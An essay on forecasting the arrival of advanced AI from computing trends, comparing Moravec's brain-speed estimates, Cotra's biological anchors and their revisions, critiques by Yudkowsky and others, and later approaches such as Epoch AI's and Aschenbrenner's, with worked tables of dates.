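Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows tenfold in about five years, so a forecaster whose estimate for the brain is ten times too low will give a date only about five years too early. If computing power grew tenfold every year, the same mistake would shift the date by only one year. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ and Carlsmith's of 10¹⁵ differ by a factor of 100, but their dates would be about ten years apart at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

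Mistakes about the growth rate behave differently, because they add to the wait for every OOM in the gap.

| Growth in computing | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 5 OOMs | Gap of 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years (0.12 OOMs a year) | 17 years | 42 years | 83 years |
| Doubles every 18 months (0.2 OOMs a year) | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| Grows tenfold every year (1 OOM a year) | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

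Confusing the first two rates shifts a forecast by seven years if the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, and by 33 years if it is 10. Early forecasters faced the largest gaps, so they most needed to know the future growth rate.

In 1998, Moravec could have extrapolated from any of three growth rates. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs then ran at about 500 million instructions per second, 5.3 orders of magnitude below his estimate for the human brain. Doubling every two years would have closed that gap in 2033, every 18 months in 2024, and every 12 months in 2016.

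Moravec thought growth might speed up further. Instead, according to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing was halving only every three or four years by about 2020. This slowdown could not have been predicted from the earlier trend, so although the third premise is true of the past, extending it to the future is only a guess.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, moving from the first level of detail to the second raises the computing power needed by 4 orders of magnitude. This delays the date when a supercomputer would be powerful enough by 14 years, and the date for a $1 million computer by 26 years. The second delay is longer because they expected supercomputers to improve almost twice as fast as $1 million computers.

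At five years per order of magnitude, a hundredfold mistake about the brain shifts the forecast by only ten years. But a forecaster must also choose a budget. Reasonable people could put the requirement anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the budget anywhere from $1,000 to $1 billion. Together these ranges span 11 orders of magnitude, or 55 years, so someone who already has a date in mind can probably find assumptions that produce it.

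### Is hardware what holds AI back?

The rule also applies only to mistakes about quantities. If researchers have enough computing power but don't know what to do with it, the wait could be any length. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that ships will do the same once they are as big as the moon. Even if he measured ships perfectly, his forecast would fail because making a ship bigger doesn't enable it to travel through space.

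Moravec had evidence that AI lacked computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second because the growing number of research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

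The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked convenient examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help much with those. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would lay off most AI researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers for the rest.

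Moravec used a simple model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a $100,000 computer that runs 100 million instructions per second. The price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The speed of a $100,000 computer must double 20 times to reach that, so AI arrives in year 20. If half the researchers leave and the others get computers twice as fast, it arrives in year 19. If only ten remain, with $10 million computers, it could arrive in year 14.

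Moravec then rejected the last case, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. That conceded much of Hanson's point. The model assumes that somebody will have found the right methods by the time the hardware is ready, which is what the two men disagreed about. Hanson replied that a proper model would show how the rate of discovery depends on both researchers and computers. Moravec had no such formula, though he still thought computing power set the pace "under current circumstances".

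The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers had enough computing power but didn't know enough about what each neuron does. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range, the whole worm would need only 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a laptop could manage in 1999. This lack of knowledge is mainly an obstacle to emulation, since other kinds of AI don't depend on understanding neurons.

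Defenders of the hardware view reply that cheap computing makes methods easier to find. Researchers with faster machines can test more ideas and return to ones that were once too slow to try, as they did with neural networks for computer vision. Training a neural network also uses computing and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so more computing can partly make up for missing knowledge.

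Chess gives a rough measure of how much hardware and software each contribute. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose comparison Astral Codex Ten reproduces, asked what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship. A team with modern programs could have won using about 50 times less computing than the winner, while a team with modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less on computing. Hardware therefore seems to have mattered more. But software seems to matter more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs stop improving long before they reach that level, however fast the computer.

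The two results are consistent if faster machines help only until the current method reaches its limit, after which somebody has to find a better one. Cheap computing makes that search easier, but forecasters can't use it to predict how long the search will take. Moravec allowed about 20 years between cheap hardware and human-level AI, and Kurzweil allowed ten, but their calculations of the brain's speed don't support either number.

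If researchers take a long time to discover how to build AI, the computing to run it may already be cheap and plentiful when they do. The Foresight Institute describes this as an "overhang". Human-level AI would then arrive later than the hardware argument predicts, but it could spread very quickly.

### Running a model and training one

These estimates of the brain's speed describe the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Developers first have to train the model, which means running it an enormous number of times while adjusting it. FLOP/s measures the speed needed to run the model, but training requires a total number of FLOP, which a fast computer can complete in weeks and a slow one in centuries.

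Training a neural network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith reports that the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, as much as classifying a billion images. A computer just fast enough to run it on ten images per second would do 10¹¹ FLOP/s and would need about three years to train it. According to Astral Codex Ten, training GPT-3 on a computer just fast enough to run it would take tens to hundreds of years. Developers avoid this wait by training models on much larger computers than the ones that later run them.

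This is one explanation of why computers matched Moravec's figure without matching people. Moravec did consider training in his 1998 paper, so Yudkowsky isn't quite fair when he writes that Moravec ignored it. Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then to copy the results. But he left those larger machines out when he worked out his date. A factor of 1,000 would add 15 years at a doubling every 18 months. A company that didn't want to wait could pay $1 million for the training computer when the robot's brain cost $1,000, a small price given that it could copy the results to every customer.

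Nobody knows whether 1,000 is the right factor, because it depends on how much training a brain-sized model would need, which can't be worked out from the brain's speed. The estimates of training compute in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. They span 17 orders of magnitude, compared with four in Carlsmith's main range for running the model.

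## The biological anchors forecast and its successors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the computing needed to train a human-level system, whereas Moravec had based his date only on the computing needed to run one. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a *transformative model*, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered only one route, training a single very large neural network, because it resembled how developers already built their best systems.

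Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* became the best-known attempt to calculate when advanced AI would arrive. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". Open Philanthropy called the 169-page report informal, but Astral Codex Ten expected it to affect millions of dollars of funding.

### Six guesses about training

Cotra could not directly measure how much computing a transformative model would need, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The table shows each anchor's median and the weight she gave it, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

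| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
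| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that a low figure would have implied that projects like AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, were already using enough computing to transform the world. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any one time, each computing about as much as a nematode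 worm.

The three network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They differ in the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while a model learning to run a company from the company's results might get feedback only after months.

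For these anchors, the calculation is a multiplication:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated that training would require 22 trillion examples and about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience. The midpoint of the medium horizon range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours, per example. Multiplying the three numbers gives 7 × 10³³ FLOP, within a factor of five of the median in the table. Shortening the horizon from nine hours to one second would cut the requirement 32,000-fold, and Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

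### From computing power to a date

She then forecast how much computing a developer could afford, using three trends:

- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

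The last trend is *algorithmic progress*. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which equals the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to get the same result.

The next table is a simplified reconstruction. It starts from Cotra's estimate that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every 2.5 years, and caps the budget at $400 billion, which is 1% of a $40 trillion economy.

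| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP bought | Gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 64 times | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $400 billion | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ | 1,000 times | 4 × 10³⁴ |

Effective compute passes the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2044. By then developers could afford the training runs implied by the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors and by about half the medium-horizon range. Together these carry 45% of the weight, so the overall median comes somewhat later. Cotra's full model, which spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude, gave an 8% chance by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

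She also published more cautious and more aggressive versions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, their medians were 2090 and 2040, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. People who quoted only "2050" left out most of the model's uncertainty.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%.

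Her most important reason was that she had required too much of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need one year.

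A model that only has to write and test code also needs less practice at long tasks. Cotra had used long horizons largely because she expected a transformative model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training it on many examples of slow learning. She no longer thought the first such models would need that ability, so she gave more weight to short horizons. One possibility she added was little more than a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain.

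She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had estimated. At the growth rate in the reconstruction, this correction moves the date by only two and a half years. Her other reasons were that deep learning had kept improving with scale, that some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected, and that profitable AI products would attract more money for research.

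Cotra also saw some evidence for later dates. She was surprised that companies hadn't done more with language models, though ChatGPT appeared a few months afterward. She counted the Chinchilla result as another reason. Her model set the network's size by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a network of that size should train on more data than she had assumed.

Several readers found this odd, because Chinchilla had shown developers how to get better results from the same amount of computing, which is a reason to expect models to reach a given level of performance sooner. It leads to later dates only if the network must be as large as the figures for the brain suggest, so the objection challenges a central assumption of the method.

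Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she rarely heard that her dates were too early, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said so.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach in a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

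- how much computing is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing it takes to build one at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot the first on a graph. In his view, they had no good measure of the second and knew almost nothing about the third, and either gap is enough to make the predicted date unreliable, however carefully someone studies the first.

He argued that biology doesn't fill the gap because it shows only what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to perform an enormous number of operations at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but often not the reverse, so some work that takes a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. He was confident that a good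 enough design could match a person with less computing than the brain uses, but he didn't think anyone could predict when someone would find it.

Yudkowsky's other main argument was that new methods change how AI uses computing. When Moravec made his forecast, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it. Hardly anyone expected developers would one day use millions of times more computing to train a system than to run it. Even in 2007, the leading entry in a $1 million contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to get much more out of a single larger one. Yudkowsky expected at least one more change of this size if AGI took until 2050, and said Cotra's parameters might not even describe the system that eventually succeeded.

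Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy replying that the model already includes algorithmic progress, and he answered by applying that assumption to the past. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computing. He thought this was plainly false, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006 and more computing wouldn't have fixed them. Christiano's chess comparison supports him, since old programs given more computing stop improving before they reach the modern level. A single rate of progress describes improvements to a method fairly well, but it can't describe the arrival of a new method that does what the old one couldn't do however much computing it had.

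He suggested that people who insisted on using biology treat evolution's computation as the amount needed to build a mind without knowing how minds work, and one brain's computation as the amount needed with a great deal of that knowledge. They could then expect the requirement to fall from the first towards the second. By his reckoning, modern training methods had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. This indicates the direction of the forecast's error, but not how fast the requirement will fall.

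Yudkowsky also noted that the forecast's date of 2050 was exactly thirty years after 2020. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. As with the twenty-year cluster in MIRI's collection, the coincidence is a reason to look at the assumptions more closely, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

### A limit or a best guess?

Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model. He said it estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training a giant network, without assuming they would build it that way. If somebody found a cheaper method first, transformative AI would arrive sooner, so the estimate was a rough upper limit on how long it would take. Cotra had made the same argument in her report.

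This answers the complaint that the model ignored new methods, because a forecaster doesn't have to predict an invention to argue that it will only bring the date forward. Another participant in the debate went further and thought that the long-horizon anchor, and probably the medium one, were upper limits on the computing needed, which would make the whole forecast tend towards dates that are too late.

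The argument works only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he expected a scaled-up GPT model to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing designs would probably be enough, given decades of further work. Neither could prove his case in 2021, and this disagreement mattered more than the one about worms and neurons.

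Yudkowsky's position also had a gap, because he wrote both that the estimate provided very little information about the date and that it was predictably too late. His imagined opponents pointed out that an estimate known to be too late does provide some information. He accepted that there was "some justice to that" and separated the two claims, basing his belief in an earlier date on his own view of AI rather than on any flaw in the model.

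Karnofsky's defence also makes the forecast less useful, since AI could arrive one year or thirty years before an upper limit, and a median would be more useful. Cotra preferred to read her result as a rough central estimate. She expected the model's dates to be too early in the short run, because data, testing and regulation would cause delays, and too late in the long run, because researchers would find other methods. She had no calculation showing that these errors would balance around 2050.

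Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 as impressive for a time when most people thought human-level AI was far off. When he wrote this, his own median forecast was about 2060, so he was judging Moravec's forecast partly by another forecast.

### The inputs after six years

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the model's inputs with what had actually happened, using a review by John Crox that relied on Epoch AI's figures. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later model, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

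| Input | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Included | Close to the forecast |
| Fall in the price of computing | Included | Close to the forecast |
| Longer training runs | Ignored | Added to growth |
| Algorithmic progress | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

The forecasts were good on the inputs that many people would have found hardest to believe, since the largest known training runs in 2020 had cost only millions of dollars. But Alexander compares growth rates, and the starting levels were less accurate, as Cotra's tenfold correction shows. Overestimates of price and budget can partly cancel when the two are combined.

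Cotra's biggest error was on algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. She had taken her figure mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks to the level that AlexNet had reached in 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

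Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made the estimate less accurate. A 16-month halving time is a gain of 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far below 200% even without the adjustment. The adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, and her choice of evidence accounts for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, with few savings left to find, while many remained on the hardest tasks.

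She had told readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main criticism was that the model mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but that criticism turned out to matter much less than his remark about algorithms.

The argument for focusing on computing had relied partly on a similar comparison. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the computing used in AI had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. According to the later figures, physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold, so the two contributed almost equally.

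### Recomputing the date

The table below shows how the later rates would have changed the forecast. The calculation starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and multiplies effective compute by 10.7 every year. It keeps Cotra's medians for the anchors and assumes that the later rates continue, spending never hits a limit, and compute is the only obstacle. The middle column uses the reconstruction of her original forecast.

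| Anchor | Reached at Cotra's rates | Reached at the later rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short-horizon network | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 2055 | 2033 |

The gap for the medium-horizon network is 11 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap would take 10.7 years. If the price of computing falls from Cotra's corrected starting point as she expected, the training run would cost about $15 billion, far below her spending limit. The evolution anchor is missing because reaching it at this pace would cost trillions of dollars.

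Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change in the forecast date. With every other input in the reconstruction unchanged, the unadjusted 16-month halving time moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2039, and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency every year moves it to 2032. Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 when he put the newer figures into Davidson's model.

The choice of anchor, which drew much of the criticism, now matters much less. The dates in the table span 28 years with Cotra's rates but only nine years with the later rates.

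If these figures are right, the lifetime anchor has already failed, because developers passed 10²⁸ effective FLOP in about 2024 without producing transformative AI. Alexander also rules out the short-horizon anchor, since METR's tests show AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. That doesn't follow, because METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long each training example must last. Developers trained today's models largely to predict the next word, yet these models can do tasks that take people hours, which makes short horizons look more plausible.

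### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander thinks the method held up well, because progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute and correcting a single input gives a date that looks sensible today. He finds the outcome encouraging for forecasters, but thinks it also shows that one wrong estimate can spoil an otherwise good model.

A critic who replied to his article argues that the method is to blame. Rough estimates work when each part is roughly right, because the errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. But this doesn't help if one factor has nothing to do with the answer. The critic thinks the worms show that Cotra was producing such factors, because what nematodes computed had no bearing on how people evolved. Alexander had defended the extreme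 anchors by noting that the high and low ones cancel, and that the most plausible anchor gives nearly the same date on its own. The critic replied that if the extreme anchors are nonsense, the fact that they cancel is no reason to trust what is left.

The critic is right about averaging, which helps only with estimates of the same quantity. The six anchors are rival theories, and at most one can be right. Averaging them describes uncertainty about which to believe but adds no information about any of them. This criticism doesn't explain the late date, though, because the medium-horizon anchor alone also gave a date decades away at Cotra's rates.

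A stronger reason to doubt Alexander's conclusion is that transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether the corrected date of about 2030 is right. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but some of today's forecasts descend from Cotra's model, which makes their agreement with it weaker evidence. The growth rates have passed a test, but only the lowest of the anchors has been tested so far.

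The error was still partly a flaw in the method. Cotra gave wide ranges for the computing required but used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, pointed this out in 2022 and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. If she had allowed for rates between 30% and 200% a year, the medium-horizon date alone would have ranged from 2032 to 2044. Her model instead gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

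Yudkowsky can claim that the forecast failed where he said it would, in its assumptions about the growth of knowledge, and he was right about the direction of the error. But he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, and so far most improvements have fitted into it. In 2021 he gave *mixture of experts*, in which only parts of a network work on each input, as an example of a technique that might upset Cotra's figures, though he doubted it would succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used an improved version. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* presents DeepSeek's improvements as an example of the ordinary trend, in which the computing power needed to match a given model falls to about a third every year.

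### How fast do algorithms improve?

The rate of 200% a year is an estimate, and other estimates differ widely. Each row below converts a published or reported figure into both forms. The figures for linear programming and older fields come from the passage of Cotra's report that Alexander reprints.

| Evidence | Computing needed halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six fields, mostly before deep learning | 13 to 36 months | 26% to 90% |
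| Cotra's 2020 assumption | 24 to 36 months | 26% to 41% |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 68% |
| Linear programming, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 90% |
| Newer data, as a reader told Cotra in 2022 | 12 months | 100% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 8 months | 200% |

Over ten years, a gain of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and a gain of 200% multiplies it by 59,000. The two results differ by 3.6 orders of magnitude, about the width of Carlsmith's main range for the brain.

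Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers usually pick a fixed level of performance and ask how much less computing it takes to reach it each year. The measured rate is slow for an old level that needed little computing to begin with and fast for a level that only the newest models reach. According to Alexander, the choice of level can change the estimate by a factor of ten. The estimates also differ in what counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's figure includes better training data, which a study of image networks trained on one fixed dataset would leave out.

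Neither kind of estimate measures progress towards transformative AI itself, as Cotra pointed out in 2020. Past efficiency gains in language and programming may not carry over to abilities that no model has yet. The rate of these gains may also depend on computing, since researchers need large experiments to find and test new methods. If companies slowed their spending, growth in both parts of effective compute could slow, and a forecast that extends each part separately would not account for this.

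### Models that speed up their own development

Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop to Cotra's. As AI takes over more research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, and the next systems can take over still more. His equations came from economic models in which research produces progress but each improvement takes more effort than the last. By Alexander's account, the change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson expected the step from automating 20% of mental work to automating all of it to take only about three and a half years.

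*Takeoff speeds update* put Epoch AI's newer trends into Davidson's model and found effective compute growing by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with 2.5 in the original. Alexander's corresponding figures are 10.7 and 3.6, though the two comparisons may cover different years. Both point to much faster growth, but they share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The loop would help most if a shortage of researchers were holding AI back. One reader of Cotra's 2022 revision doubted this, noting that the big jumps on MATH and MMLU had come from combining fairly simple ideas with enormous amounts of computing. Faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Moravec ran into the same problem when he asked how far ten people with very fast computers could get. Davidson's result depends on how well researchers and computing can substitute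 for each other in AI research, which nobody has measured.

### Forecasting without the brain

Epoch AI's *direct approach*, also from 2023, replaced the biological comparison with scaling laws. The gap between a language model's loss and the lowest possible loss measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a person's.

If the excess is 0.01 per token, each token gives the judge 0.01 units of evidence on average. The judge needs ln 99, or about 4.6 units, to reach odds of 99 to 1, which would take about 460 tokens, roughly a page. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a scientific paper, the excess would have to fall to about 0.0005. A model that good could write papers that even an ideal judge could barely distinguish from a scientist's, so it could presumably do much of the scientist's work.

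If every tenfold increase in computing cut the excess by 30%, reaching that point would take almost nine such increases. Human judges are far from ideal, so a much weaker model might be enough. The estimate is again closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a model can be useful without imitating people perfectly.

This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to biology, but it relies on extending a scaling law far beyond the tested range. It also assumes that written text captures the ability in question. A model that accurately predicts how a paper describes an experiment may not be able to choose which experiment to do next.

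*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, used a simpler method that he called "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He projected that physical compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms would add another half, so effective compute would grow roughly tenfold every year. He added a separate gain from "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to think.

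Unlike Cotra, who compared models with the brain, Aschenbrenner compared them with earlier models. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. He expected a jump of similar size by 2027 and thought it plausible that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

His growth rates have held up well. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 3.6 for computing and 3 for algorithms. Individual models have differed widely from his trend. His rule implied about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a leading model in mid-2025, but Meta's largest Llama 4 model, still in training at the time, had used about a sixth of that.

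The deadline for the claim about researchers is the end of 2027. This claim is the weakest part of the argument because Aschenbrenner counted the inputs carefully but judged the outputs by impression. He compared them to school ages, and equal steps on that scale don't mean equal progress. An AI at the level of a high-school student that improved by the same amount again might reach the level of a graduate or a professor, or it might become superhuman at mathematics and still be unable to plan a party.

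### GPT-5 and the meaning of training compute

All these forecasts assume that training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 made this harder to believe, because it was much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming though it was probably trained with less compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but outside estimates suggest GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, took more than 10²⁶. Until then, each new generation of GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last.

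Ordinary algorithmic progress doesn't seem to be enough to explain this. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. That would raise GPT-5's total to the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still slightly below the minimum estimate for GPT-4.5. The figures are rough, but they are no reason to expect a large improvement.

Much of the improvement probably came from *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI also let the model work through a problem at length before answering, which uses computing power when the model runs rather than in training. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better base model, and that OpenAI may have found RL a better use of money than more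 of the usual training on text.

Two models with the same total training compute could therefore have very different abilities. A FLOP spent on RL may improve a model's mathematics far more than one spent on predicting text, but improve its general knowledge less. Cotra's formula also has no term for the time a model spends thinking, so a forecaster who used it and knew GPT-5's exact training compute would still have underestimated the model's abilities.

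Alexander accepts that the new techniques changed the trend in time horizons in 2024, but considers the effect too small to matter in a forecast that spans 12 orders of magnitude. The critic thinks this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. One reader who defended Cotra replied that long thinking soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, and that RL is at least a thousand times less efficient than ordinary training. On this view, the techniques gave developers a one-off gain worth about two years of progress but did not change the longer-term trend.

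The defence may turn out to be right. Developers had spent very little on RL before 2024, so they could increase it quickly at first. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up that pace. Once RL takes a large share of the budget, further growth will again depend on larger budgets and cheaper chips. Training compute would then become a better guide to ability, but forecasters would have to measure the relationship again using models trained with this much RL, since the earlier estimates came largely from models trained to predict text.
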